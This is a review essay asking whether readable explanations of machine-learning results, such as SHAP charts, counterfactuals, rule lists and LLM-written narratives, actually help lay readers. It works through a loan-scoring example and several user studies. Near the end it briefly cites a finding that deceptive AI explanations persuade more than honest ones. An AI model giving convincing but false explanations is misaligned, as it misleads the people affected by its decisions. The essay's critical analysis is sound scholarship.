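# Whether readable outputs make machine-learning results understandable to non-experts

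## The claim and the explanations that lay readers are given

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the results of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Much of the early work was meant to help programmers find faults in their own systems. XAI methods now also produce explanations for lay readers, meaning people without training in machine learning who receive a system's result or are affected by it, such as an applicant whom a bank turns down or a patient whose scan a hospital's software flags. These readers get a short list of reasons, a chart, or a few sentences of ordinary prose, and rarely see any mathematics. It is easy to confuse how readable such an explanation is with how much they gain from it.

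### Models, features and predictions

Machine learning builds a program from examples. A developer gives a training algorithm records of past cases, each with known facts and a known outcome, and the algorithm searches for a formula that reproduces the outcomes from the facts as closely as possible. That formula is the trained model, which Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) describe in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* as a mapping from features to fitted values. A feature is one item of input, such as income or age. The model's output for a new case is called a prediction, even when it isn't about the future, as when a model labels a photograph.

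Suppose that a lender's model scores loan applications like this:

score = 40 + 0.5 × income − 0.4 × debt − 5 × missed payments

Income is in thousands, debt is a percentage of income, and the lender requires a score of 50. An applicant with an income of 50, debt of 35 per cent and two missed payments scores 40 + 25 − 14 − 10 = 41, so the lender refuses the loan.

This is a toy example, but real scorecards need not be much bigger. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) trained one on a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, and it uses only five features. More points mean higher risk. The scorecard adds 9 points for any past delinquency, up to 15 for heavy use of revolving credit, and 1 for having eight or more open credit lines and loans. It makes small deductions for being 52 or older and for having a real-estate loan.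 A total of 9 or less corresponds to a 2.8 per cent risk of serious delinquency within two years, and a total of 25 or more to a 90 per cent risk.

The applicant in the toy example learns from the bare result only that the score fell nine points short, not why. Someone with an income of 90, debt of 60 per cent and four missed payments also scores 41, for quite different reasons. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that a yes or no is also inadequate in fraud detection, because people need to know which factors led the system to flag a transaction and how certain the prediction is.

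### The kinds of explanation

Here, an explanation is anything shown to a reader to convey how or why a model reached a result. The most direct kind is the model itself, if it is small enough to show whole. Examples include the loan equation, a decision tree (a branching series of questions that ends in an answer) and a list of rules. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) prints a complete rule list for predicting whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences, and no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts that takes in more than 130 factors.

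Many models do not fit on a page. A deep neural network can contain millions of interacting numbers, and for a model like that developers usually compute a separate, simpler explanation after the fact. A common choice is feature importance, which gives each feature a number for how much it mattered. The best-known method is SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The calculation starts from the average prediction, brings in the applicant's features one at a time, and records how far each one moves the expected result. Where features interact, the order makes a difference, so SHAP averages over every possible order. For an equation like the lender's, and assuming that the features vary independently of one another, all of this reduces to one line:

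contribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

Say that the average applicant has an income of 60, debt of 30 per cent and 0.5 missed payments, which gives a score of 55.5. The refused applicant's income then contributes 0.5 × (50 − 60) = −5 points, debt contributes −0.4 × (35 − 30) = −2, and missed payments contribute −5 × (2 − 0.5) = −7.5. Together they account for the whole drop from 55.5 to 41. The applicant might see them as a chart:

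```
Average applicant    55.5
Income               −5.0   ██████████
Debt                 −2.0   ████
Missed payments      −7.5   ███████████████
This applicant       41.0
```

A counterfactual explanation leaves the weights out altogether and names a small change to the input that would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for automated decisions, with the case of a person who is denied a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. For the applicant here it could read:

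> We refused your loan. With an income of 68,000, or with no missed payments, you would have qualified.

Both halves are right, since an income of 68 brings the score to exactly 50 and a clean payment record brings it to 51. One missed payment instead of two would not have been enough, at 46. Cutting debt to 12.5 per cent would also have worked. One decision often has several counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues think a varied set may help people more than the smallest change alone, since the person may not be able to make that change.

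An individual conditional expectation curve, or ICE curve, extends this idea over a range of values. It plots how the prediction for one person changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. For the refused applicant, the curve for income is a straight line that climbs half a point per thousand and crosses 50 at an income of 68 thousand. The average applicant's line is parallel, 9.5 points higher, and crosses 50 at 49 thousand. In more complicated models, the lines need not be parallel. Goldstein and colleagues introduced ICE curves because the older method plots only the average of the individual lines, which can hide differences between them. They simulated 1,000 cases in which one feature raised the outcome for some and lowered it for the rest. The average line was nearly flat, as if the feature did not matter, while the individual curves showed both slopes.

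Heatmaps, roughly the image equivalent of feature importance for tables, colour the regions of an image that most influenced the result. Bruckert, Finzel and Schmid (2020), in *The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support*, describe their use on images of tumour tissue, where the coloured areas can point a pathologist to the structures behind a prediction. A heatmap shows which part of the image mattered but, as Rudin points out, not what the network does with that part.

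The newest kind of explanation is prose written by a language model. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of the data, the prediction, and a table of each feature's value and SHAP value. They asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences that covered the most important features and ended with a summary. In one example, also a refused loan, the story attributes the refusal to the applicant's overdrawn account, unemployment, low savings and recent borrowing. It also describes the applicant as owning their home, although the table lists "rent".

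*Narrative* has a fairly specific meaning in this work. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) distinguishes it from a mere description, which puts the importance scores into words without connecting them. A description of the loan result would be "income contributed −5 points, debt −2 and missed payments −7.5". A narrative would be closer to this:

> Your application fell short mainly because of two missed payments. Your income, below our average applicant's, and your slightly higher debt lowered the score further.

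The equation, the chart, the counterfactual and these two sentences all concern the same refusal and are all correct, but they differ in how much of the model a reader could recover from them. This is partly because some explanations are global and others are local. In Bruckert and colleagues' account, a global explanation covers how the model works in general, and a local one covers why it produced a particular output. The equation is global because anyone who has it can work out any applicant's score. The chart is local, so its numbers do not carry over to other people. An applicant who earns exactly 60 would see a contribution of 0 for income, although income has the same weight in the model. Feature importance can also be global if it scores a feature's effect across all cases, for example by shuffling the feature's values among the applicants and measuring how much worse the predictions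 become.

### The argument from readability

Researchers who turn technical explanations into prose usually start from a complaint about the reader's difficulty. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) describes many existing explanations as too complex for non-experts, who must spend considerable effort on interpreting them. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) presents human-readable narratives as a promising solution. Behind this hope there is an argument with three steps:

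1. If an explanation is readable, a lay reader comprehends it.
2. A reader who comprehends the explanation understands how the model reached its result.
3. A reader who understands that has what people want an explanation for.

The second half of this chain closely resembles existing theory. *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (Speith, Speith and colleagues, 2023) summarises two influential models of explainability in which explanatory information leads to understanding, and understanding affects whether people get what they want from a system. Prose explanations add readability as the first link. The conclusion that a readable explanation gives lay readers what they need depends on every link.

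Readability is how easily a reader can take in the content of an explanation, and researchers measure it in several ways. Comprehension is grasping that content. An applicant who looks at a chart and sees that missed payments lowered their score more than anything else has comprehended it. If unfamiliar notation or too much information prevents comprehension, making the explanation more readable should help. A SHAP chart can list dozens of features, whereas Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle only about seven items at once. The same reasoning supports using small models. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers disagree about what makes a model interpretable but generally accept that rules, scores, regressions and trees are comprehensible when they have few parameters.

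There is also experimental support. Martens and colleagues had 68 lay people play a bank employee and answer questions about credit decisions, once with a story and once with a SHAP chart. With the story, 83.8 per cent chose the best one-sentence summary of why an applicant received the assessment, compared with 33.8 per cent with the chart. When asked which statement matched the explanation, they did only slightly better with the story (67.6 against 61.7 per cent), a difference that could be due to chance. Each question concerned a different applicant, so differences between the cases may explain some of the large gap. *ContextualSHAP* (2025), which describes software that adds GPT-written text to SHAP charts, also reports that users in a healthcare case study found the text more understandable than the charts alone. This is weaker evidence than correct answers because it shows only how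 understandable the text seemed to them.

Understanding requires more than comprehension. It means being able to use the result in ways that require a correct idea of how it came about, such as working out that the refused applicant would have scored 46 with an income of 60. Comprehension might be expected to bring this ability because an explanation is an account of how the model got its result, so a person who has grasped the explanation would seem to have grasped how the result came about. The case is strongest for small models. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", and Rudin holds that such models provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the models compute. An applicant who comprehends the loan equation can recalculate the score by hand, and it is hard to see what else there is to understand about the calculation.

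For larger models, the argument depends on how closely the explanation is tied to the output. Lundberg and Lee require the contributions and the starting value to add up to the prediction, so a SHAP chart accounts for the prediction's full difference from the average. Martens and colleagues also asked their participants how a change in two features would probably affect the model's decision. With the story, 64.7 per cent answered correctly, compared with 48.5 per cent with the chart. This question comes closer to testing understanding than choosing a summary does, and participants again did better with the more readable format.

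The remaining link is between understanding and what people want. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, treat satisfying the interests, goals and needs of the people concerned as the main aim of explanations. Wachter and colleagues name three aims for someone subject to a decision: to understand why it was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to know what to change to get a different result. They believe that counterfactuals can serve all three without explaining the model's internal logic. Still, understanding how the model reached its result would seem to help a person pursue each aim. Buschmeier and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, explicitly connect understanding to action by treating deep understanding, which includes knowing how to do or decide something, as a precondition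 for agency.

In the loan case, the connection looks almost trivial. An applicant who knows that two missed payments lowered the score by ten points can check the lender's records. If both entries are mistakes, the correct score is 51 and the applicant has grounds for a challenge. If the entries are accurate, the applicant knows that an income of 68 would be enough and can judge whether that is achievable.

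## What makes an explanation readable

Whether readability leads to comprehension depends partly on what *readable* means. Linguists distinguish it from legibility, which is how easily a reader can make out what is on the page. A contract in large, clear type is legible, but dense legal sentences can still make it hard to read. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, apply this distinction to XAI in a model called CUE (Cognitive Understanding of Explanations). CUE divides the reader's work into three stages and pairs each with a property of the explanation that makes that stage easier. The examples are adapted from theirs:

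| Property | What the reader does | Good example | Poor example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Perception: picks out the parts | A heatmap in strong red and blue with sharp edges | A heatmap in overlapping pastels |
| Readability | Comprehension: takes in the content | A decision tree with at most five layers | A tree with more than 20 nested branches |
| Interpretability | Interpretation: works out why the model gave this result | A refusal that names the shortfall in income | "Model output reflects input patterns" |

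An applicant can perceive the chart for the refused loan if the bars stand out from the background. To comprehend it, they also have to understand that a longer bar means a larger effect and a minus sign means a lower score. To interpret it, they have to understand why they scored 41 points when the average applicant scores 55.5.

Other researchers use these words differently. Paterakis and colleagues define interpretability as presenting a model's behaviour in terms people can easily understand, and note that some papers treat it as a synonym for comprehensibility. When the word is used this way, an "interpretable" explanation may only be one that is easy to read.

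Labarta and colleagues describe all three properties as belonging to the explanation. But they think comprehension also depends on how well the reader knows the conventions of the display, and interpretation on how much the reader knows about the subject and the model. So it is hard to call an explanation readable without saying for whom. For example, a data analyst might easily read a SHAP chart that baffles the person whose loan decision it explains.

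To test CUE, Labarta and colleagues varied only the legibility of an explanation. They recruited 455 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each person 16 images with heatmaps of what had influenced an image classifier. The heatmaps used blue-white-red, the similar Coolwarm scheme, or Cividis, a scheme designed for people with colour vision deficiency. For each image, participants judged whether the classifier was right and rated their confidence, their effort and how efficiently they could work.

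On average, participants judged 51.4 per cent of the cases correctly, about as well as by tossing a coin, though their mean confidence was 73 per cent. The colour scheme made no significant difference to accuracy. The 78 participants who reported a visual impairment, most of them colour-blind, were less confident than the others and found that the task took more effort. Cividis did not close the gap in confidence, which was 0.30 with blue-white-red, 0.46 with Cividis and 0.52 with Coolwarm, on a scale from 0 (no difference between the groups) to 1 (complete separation).

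Labarta and colleagues take this as support for CUE because the colours affected how people experienced the explanations, but the support is fairly thin. They measured readability only by participants' own ratings of confidence and efficiency, and nobody had to say what a heatmap showed. Accuracy was already so close to chance that the experiment was unlikely to detect a colour scheme that made people's judgements worse. The heatmaps may also have contained too little evidence about whether the classifier was right for better colours to help. CUE is still useful for distinguishing the three properties, but this experiment doesn't establish how one leads to the next.

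### Plain language and its measures

Researchers wanted readable results long before the current interest in XAI. In *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, Michalski (1983) wanted learning programs to produce descriptions like those a human expert might give of the same data. People should be able to grasp each part of such a description as a single chunk of information and state it directly in natural language. The loan equation comes close to this standard, unlike the millions of numbers in a deep network, because "each missed payment subtracts five points" fully states one of its terms.

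Michalski required the model itself to be readable. When a developer asks a language model to write up the results of a deep network, only the write-up meets that requirement, and the developer still has to show that the write-up describes the network accurately.

The best-known measure of plain language requires no grasp of the text at all. Rudolf Flesch's reading-ease formula, from 1948, uses two averages:

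reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means easier text. By convention, 60 to 70 is plain English and anything above 90 is very easy. Suppose that the lender writes:

> You were refused since you missed two bills.

The sentence has eight words and nine syllables, as only *refused* has more than one. Its score is 206.835 − 1.015 × 8 − 84.6 × 9/8 = 206.835 − 8.12 − 95.175, or about 103.5. Now suppose that the lender writes this instead:

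> You were refused since you moved two times.

This sentence also has eight words and nine syllables, so it also scores 103.5. But it is false, because the lender's model has no feature for moving house. The scrambled sentence "Bills two missed you since refused were you" also scores 103.5.

The formula can even give a clearer sentence a lower score. *Since* can refer to a time as well as a reason, and *payments* is more exact than *bills*, so "You were refused because you missed two payments" is probably the clearest version. But it has two more syllables, so its score drops to 82.4.

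The Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which many word processors report, combines the same two averages with different weights to give an American school grade. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) object that such measures leave out meaning and context and may not account properly for specialist terms. For example, *lien* is a short word that many borrowers would not know.

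For their own work, the Google researchers had the language model Gemini rate readability from 1 to 10, and adjusted its instructions until the ratings fitted human judgements of 129 pairs of texts. They checked content separately, by breaking the original text into single claims and looking for each one in the simpler version. A good readability score was therefore never enough on its own, which seems right, since the sentence about moving house would pass any test of readability.

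### Rules, trees and tables

Developers often use size to judge the readability of a set of rules or a decision tree, since syllable counts are not much use there, but size can be measured in several ways. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) points out that everyone would prefer a tree with five nodes to one with 5,000, but that it isn't obvious whether developers should aim for fewer nodes or shorter paths. A tree with five layers of yes-or-no questions can have 32 endings, yet a loan applicant answers only five questions to reach their own. The length of that path probably matters most to someone checking a single decision. The size of the whole tree matters more to someone who wants to know how the lender treats everybody else.

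The best format also seems to depend on the task. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) compared formats in credit scoring. Lage and colleagues report that people in that study preferred decision tables, which lay out combinations of conditions in a grid, and were more accurate with them. But they also cite Subramanian and colleagues (1992), who found that people preferred trees to tables in games.

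Two larger sets of experiments tested what makes one format, the rule set, easier or harder to understand. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people and gave them rules about aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. For example, an alien might want fruit and grains in windy weather. Participants checked whether a recommended meal fitted the rules, given some facts about the alien. Other participants did the same with alien symptoms and medicines.

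The researchers varied the number of lines, how often the same conditions came up, and the number of new concepts. A new concept might be a line defining "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", which the reader then needed for a later rule. Lage and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, recruited another 900 people and added two tasks. In one, participants worked out a suitable recommendation themselves. In the other, they decided whether changing one fact would change the answer. The table gives the estimated effect on the time that people took to reach a correct answer, in seconds:

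| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues: food / medicine | Lage and colleagues: food / medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 / +3.3 | +1.0 / +1.2 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 / +4.6 | +5.9 / +6.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +2.4 / +2.1 | +0.9 / +1.9 |
| Spelling concepts out in the rules instead of naming them | −15.3 / −11.8 | −7.9 / −13.0 |

The exact figures varied between experiments. An extra line added about three times as much time in the earlier experiments as in the later ones. In the later experiments, the effect of repetition was also too small to be statistically significant. But each new concept added several seconds in all four comparisons.

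The last row shows that naming a recurring combination of conditions slowed people down, which surprised the researchers. They had expected names to save time because psychologists have long known that grouping items into familiar chunks makes them easier to handle. For example, CIAFBINSA is hard to remember until one sees CIA, FBI and NSA in it. Lage and colleagues suggest that the extra definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. People also already know those abbreviations, whereas they have to learn and look up a new name such as "windy". A lender may be making the same mistake if it writes "your repayment index was low" and defines the index in a footnote, when "you missed two payments" would be easier to understand.

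Greater complexity made people slower and less satisfied, but had little effect on how often they were right. In the later experiments, none of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy. These results may understate the effect of complexity on accuracy, because both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty was likely to show up as extra time. They also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, and Lage and colleagues kept only 367 of their 900 recruits. Many of the others were probably rushing to get paid, but some may have found the rules too hard. Outside an experiment, an applicant with a refusal letter has no practice round and may just stop reading.

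In the pilot studies, people seemed to find the rules easier to follow as separate lines than as paragraphs. Printing the conditions in one colour and the recommendations in another also helped. These were informal impressions rather than measurements, but they make sense for a task in which the reader has to find the one rule that applies.

### The names of features

A short, simple sentence can still confuse readers if they don't understand one of its nouns. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, give the example of an applicant who learns that their "income" and "character" were too low. Most people know what income is, but it is much less clear what a lender means by "character" or how anyone could measure it, and rewriting the rest of the sentence won't clarify that.

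Rossberg and colleagues' scale is a questionnaire for finding such features before a developer trains the model. A sample of the intended readers rates each feature on statements such as "I know what this feature represents", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the average is the feature's score. Numerical features have eight statements and categorical features have nine. The researchers selected the statements from a longer list using ratings from 1,440 people, each of whom rated three features from hiring, medicine or lending. The statements fall into two groups: whether people know what the feature and its values mean, and whether they think the feature belongs in the decision.

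The second group includes a statement that it is fair for the feature to influence the outcome, which is an odd thing to count towards understandability. If a lender uses postcodes, an applicant who knows what a postcode is but strongly objects to its use might give 5 to all six statements about meaning and 1 to the three about the decision. The average is 33/9, or about 3.7. Someone who is unsure what "character" means but fully approves of its use could give six 3s and three 5s, which also average 3.7. The scale also measures what people believe they understand, without testing whether they do.

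In *Improving explanations* (2026), Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues then used the scale to choose a model's features, but left evaluation by readers for later. They carried it out in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), using one dataset about customers who leave a phone company and another for predicting who smokes from medical measurements. For each dataset, they trained one model on the five most informative features and another on the five that people found most understandable among the eight or nine most informative. For smoking, the second model used age and weight instead of serum creatinine and the enzyme Gtp.

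Using the clearer features barely changed the model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates for the two possible outcomes. It went from 75.4 to 75.3 per cent for the phone customers and from 75.4 to 75.5 per cent for the smokers. Limiting the model to five features may have reduced accuracy much more. A similar model with all 24 medical features averaged 83.1 per cent, but Rossberg and colleagues set it up a little differently, so the comparison is only rough.

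Sixty participants then compared explanations from the two models side by side and chose the one they understood better. They picked the one with clearer features in 185 of 300 choices about phone customers and 200 of 300 about smokers. Another 59 people rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. Explanations with clearer features scored about one point higher for phone customers and less than a tenth of a point higher for smokers, and neither difference was significant. Rossberg and colleagues consider the direct comparison more sensitive, and they are probably right. But an applicant normally gets only one explanation, which is closer to the rating task, where clearer features made no significant difference.

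### Turning feature importance into prose

In that experiment, a program wrote the explanations from a template. It calculated SHAP values, sorted the features into those that supported the prediction and those that counted against it, and then compared each number with the average. The explanations are easy to check but stiff, with phrases such as "their Tech Support is no".

A language model can write more naturally. Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, describe a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that uses GPT-4o to turn SHAP values into prose. For the refused loan, it would work roughly as follows:

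1. A program calculates the SHAP value of each feature.
2. The software keeps the features with the largest contributions and lists the name, value and contribution of each: (missed payments, 2, −7.5), (income, 50, −5), (debt, 35, −2).
3. The developer adds a note on how to read this list and another on what the model predicts, so that −7.5 comes out as points and not as pounds.
4. The developer also supplies a few examples of explanations in the preferred style.
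5. GPT-4o writes the explanation.
6. A second set of prompts has GPT-4o grade the text for accuracy, completeness and fluency, and a formula grades its length. If the grades are too low, the software can show the ordinary chart instead.

The fluency grade measures how closely the text resembles the developer's examples. The conciseness grade depends on word count. With an allowance of ten words per feature, an explanation of three features gets full marks up to 30 words, half marks at 45 and none at 60 or more.

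Zytek and colleagues tried this on nine sets of explanations, about house prices, poisonous mushrooms, students' results and suspicious PDF files. Without style examples, GPT-4o's text scored 4 out of 4 for accuracy and completeness, but only 2.5 for fluency and 0.9 for conciseness. One handwritten example raised fluency to 3.6 and conciseness to 3.7, while accuracy fell to 3.3 and completeness to 3.5. One handwritten example plus three that the system had generated and graded itself gave the best overall balance, with scores between 3.7 and 3.8 on all four measures. Zytek told MIT News in the article *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language* that the team had to find and fix the mistakes one at a time. Errors became more likely as the researchers added more guidelines to control the style.

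The grader may have wrongly taken off some of these marks. In one of the sets about PDF files, the average accuracy grade was zero, possibly because the examples used phrases like "the larger file size" and the grader had no other files to compare with. Similarly, the loan explanation's phrase "Your income, below our average applicant's" is true, but the list of names, values and contributions doesn't include the average income. Comparisons like this often make a number meaningful to a lay reader, but a developer who wants them has to supply the averages too.

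In its second step, before GPT-4o writes anything, the system chooses how many features to include. Another member of the team, Kalyan Veeramachaneni, told MIT News that natural language spares researchers this choice, which they have to make when they draw a chart, but prose may only make the omitted features harder to notice.

No lay readers took part in this evaluation. GPT-4o graded the kind of text it produces itself. Its grades for accuracy and completeness agreed with human labels in 96 per cent of the 50 test cases for each, but those labels recorded whether the text matched the SHAP values, so they could not show whether anyone would find it easier to understand.

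*ContextualSHAP* describes a similar system that is tailored more to the reader. The developer can replace cryptic feature names with ordinary ones, describe each feature and its units, explain what the model is for, and choose the language and whether the explanation is for a general or an expert reader. The software sends all this to GPT with the SHAP values, the chart, and definitions of the chart's symbols. The definitions are included because GPT had sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the individual. In the loan case, that mistake would mean telling the applicant that they had scored 55.5, the average prediction.

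Its developers showed explanations of a model for liver disease to five lay people and two doctors. The lay participants rated how understandable the explanations were out of 5, giving 1.55 to the charts alone, 2.64 to the charts with generic GPT text, and 3.28 to the charts with text tailored to the context. Even the highest score is barely above the middle of the scale, and the lay participants gave the tailored version only 2.6 for relevance to their own knowledge and background. The doctors' ratings rose less, from 3.25 to 4.2, and they wanted shorter text. With so few participants and only ratings to go on, we can say at most that some lay readers seem to like having the chart put into words.

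### Plainer text and tested comprehension

Much better evidence on wording comes from outside XAI. Guidroz and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 4,563 people and 31 short texts about medicine, biology, law, finance, literature and technology. Some participants read the original text, some read a version that Gemini had been told to simplify while keeping the content, and others saw both. The researchers excluded people with a background in the subject. After each text, participants answered two multiple-choice questions with five options each.

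People who read the original got 44.3 per cent of the answers right with the text still in view, and people who read the simplified version got 48.2 per cent, a difference of 3.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The improvement was still about four points when participants could no longer look back at the text. The gain varied widely by subject matter. It was 14.6 points for excerpts from biomedical papers, 5.5 for finance and 3.5 for law.

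The biggest improvement on any question, 38 points, came from a passage about a lung disease. The original mentioned "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma". The simplified version referred to damage to the lung tissue from emphysema and explained that emphysema is a disease of the air sacs. It was longer than the original. Explaining unfamiliar terms seems to be what helped, and a word limit would have discouraged it.

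Participants also felt more confident with the simplified texts and found the questions easier, including in some subject areas where their accuracy hardly improved. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor substitute for testing comprehension, which is a good reason to be cautious about the heatmap experiment and the ratings for *ContextualSHAP*.

The participants were paid survey-takers with no particular interest in the texts, which probably lowered the scores in every group. A patient reading about their own scan would try harder, and might gain either more or less from simpler wording. The texts also weren't explanations of machine-learning results. The closest comparison is the experiment by Martens and colleagues, where readers of stories outscored readers of SHAP charts by 50 points on choosing the right summary of a credit decision. But every story had to end with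 a summary, so its readers had an advantage on that question.

The first step of the argument therefore holds as a tendency for wording and layout. Plainer text makes comprehension more likely but doesn't guarantee it, as more than half of the answers about the simplified texts were still wrong. The benefit also depends on what made the explanation difficult. A few added words could greatly help a patient whose explanation mentions serum creatinine. Simpler wording would help the loan applicant much less, because they already know what income, debt and missed payments are.

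## What people accept as an explanation

A reader can understand a statement and still not accept it as an explanation. If a lender wrote "We refused your loan because you scored 41 and we require 50", the applicant would understand the sentence but would want to know why they scored 41. People also sometimes accept explanations that they have hardly read, or that contain no information.

### Why this and not that

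*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) is an influential review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on what people look for in an explanation. Miller thought most explainable AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although other fields had studied the question for decades.

According to Miller, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. The philosopher Peter Lipton calls this alternative the foil, and people often leave it unspoken. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if someone wants to know why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not if they want to know why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since the heat would explain either choice.

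The refused applicant could have several foils in mind. Each comparison case in this table differs from the applicant in only one feature and scores 51, which is enough for a loan:

| The applicant's question | The comparison case | The difference |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me and not my neighbour? | No missed payments | Missed payments |
| Why did you refuse me and not my colleague? | An income of 70 | Income |
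| Why did you refuse me this year and not last year? | Debt of 10 per cent | Debt |

Each answer is true and complete for its own question but useless for the other two. Lipton argues that contrastive explanations are easier to give than complete ones because the explainer needs to mention only what differs between the two cases. A SHAP chart also has a foil, the average applicant, but most people who have just been refused a loan want to know why they didn't reach 50, not why they scored below average. A counterfactual explanation comes closer to answering their question.

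Even with a clear foil, people expect to hear only one or two causes, and they prefer unusual ones. The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 required oxygen in the atmosphere as well as a faulty seal, but oxygen is present at every launch, so people cite the seal. In the loan equation, the 40 points that everyone starts with are like the oxygen. If everyone started with 49, this applicant would have qualified, but hardly anyone would accept "because we start everyone at 40" as the reason for a refusal. As a result, explanations tend to focus on the applicant's record and leave out the lender's own choices.

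People also like explanations that cite few causes, account for many facts and fit what they already believe. Miller describes an experiment about a woman called Cheryl with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. Participants preferred pregnancy as the explanation to a combination of lack of exercise, mononucleosis and a stomach virus. That seems sensible, since three separate problems are unlikely to occur at once. But in later experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, people still tended to choose a single cause when they had figures showing that several causes were more likely. The figures did weaken this preference.

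In the loan case, "You are living beyond your means" would connect the low income, the debt and the missed payments. Some applicants might find it more satisfying than three separate deductions, even though the lender's model doesn't calculate whether people live beyond their means. Many people would probably also believe that missed payments were the reason for a refusal even if the model ignored them, because lenders often refuse loans for that reason.

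Miller also found that people want causes rather than statistics, which is awkward for machine learning. A student who asks why they got 50 per cent in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most of the class did too. Yet if the loan applicant asks why they lose five points for a missed payment, the only answer available from the model is that the training algorithm chose that number because it fitted the records of past borrowers, which is a statistical answer.

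Miller describes explanations that people find satisfying, which need not be true. The explainer's goals may also differ from the listener's. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation might sometimes be better if the aim is to win someone's trust or get them to act in some positive way. A dishonest explainer can exploit the same preferences, and *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that this works.

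The advantage of contrastive explanations is less clear when people evaluate software. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) compared them with full explanations for programs that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Participants did not consistently prefer contrastive explanations, but they trusted the system more when given them, and the system was in fact trustworthy. Preferences may have been mixed because a contrastive explanation can compare the program's action with an alternative the reader would never have considered. Participants trusted the system less with full explanations than with none, perhaps because the full explanations were too long or complex.

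### Reasons without content

If people partly judge an explanation by its form, an empty one might be enough. The classic test is by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. At the City University of New York, an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine and asked to go first, with either 5 or 20 pages. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and big if they had more. This is how many people agreed:

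| Reason given | Small favour | Big favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| "because I have to make copies" | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

Everyone at a copying machine has to make copies, so giving that as a reason adds nothing to the request. Langer and colleagues call such information "placebic", after the placebo. It worked as well as a real reason when the favour was small, but had no effect when the favour was big. They interpret this as people following a script in which they agree to a favour if it comes with a reason, and pay attention to the reason only when agreeing would inconvenience them.

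The evidence for this script is rather slim. The whole effect of the empty reason was five extra people saying yes, and the advantage of the real reason for big favours was not quite statistically significant. Valerie Folkes used the same method in the four studies of *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). In the first, with 82 people, agreement depended on the kind of reason the experimenter gave, which suggests that people took in at least some of the content.

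Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, ran a similar study with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty participants planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations, and ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten learned that the app used the details to calculate calorie and nutritional needs, and also saw how certain the recommendations were.

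Eight of the ten participants given placebic explanations agreed that they understood how the algorithm processed the data and arrived at its results, compared with six given real explanations and two given none. On most questions about trust, the typical answer was the same for placebic and real explanations, and one point higher on a five-point scale than for no explanation. Four people in each group given explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without them did.

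These results are only suggestive, since the groups were tiny and all the participants had a background in IT, unlike most lay readers. The placebic explanations also had some content. One included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is worthless, but the four people who chose the salad said they had wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise and not to the form of the explanation.

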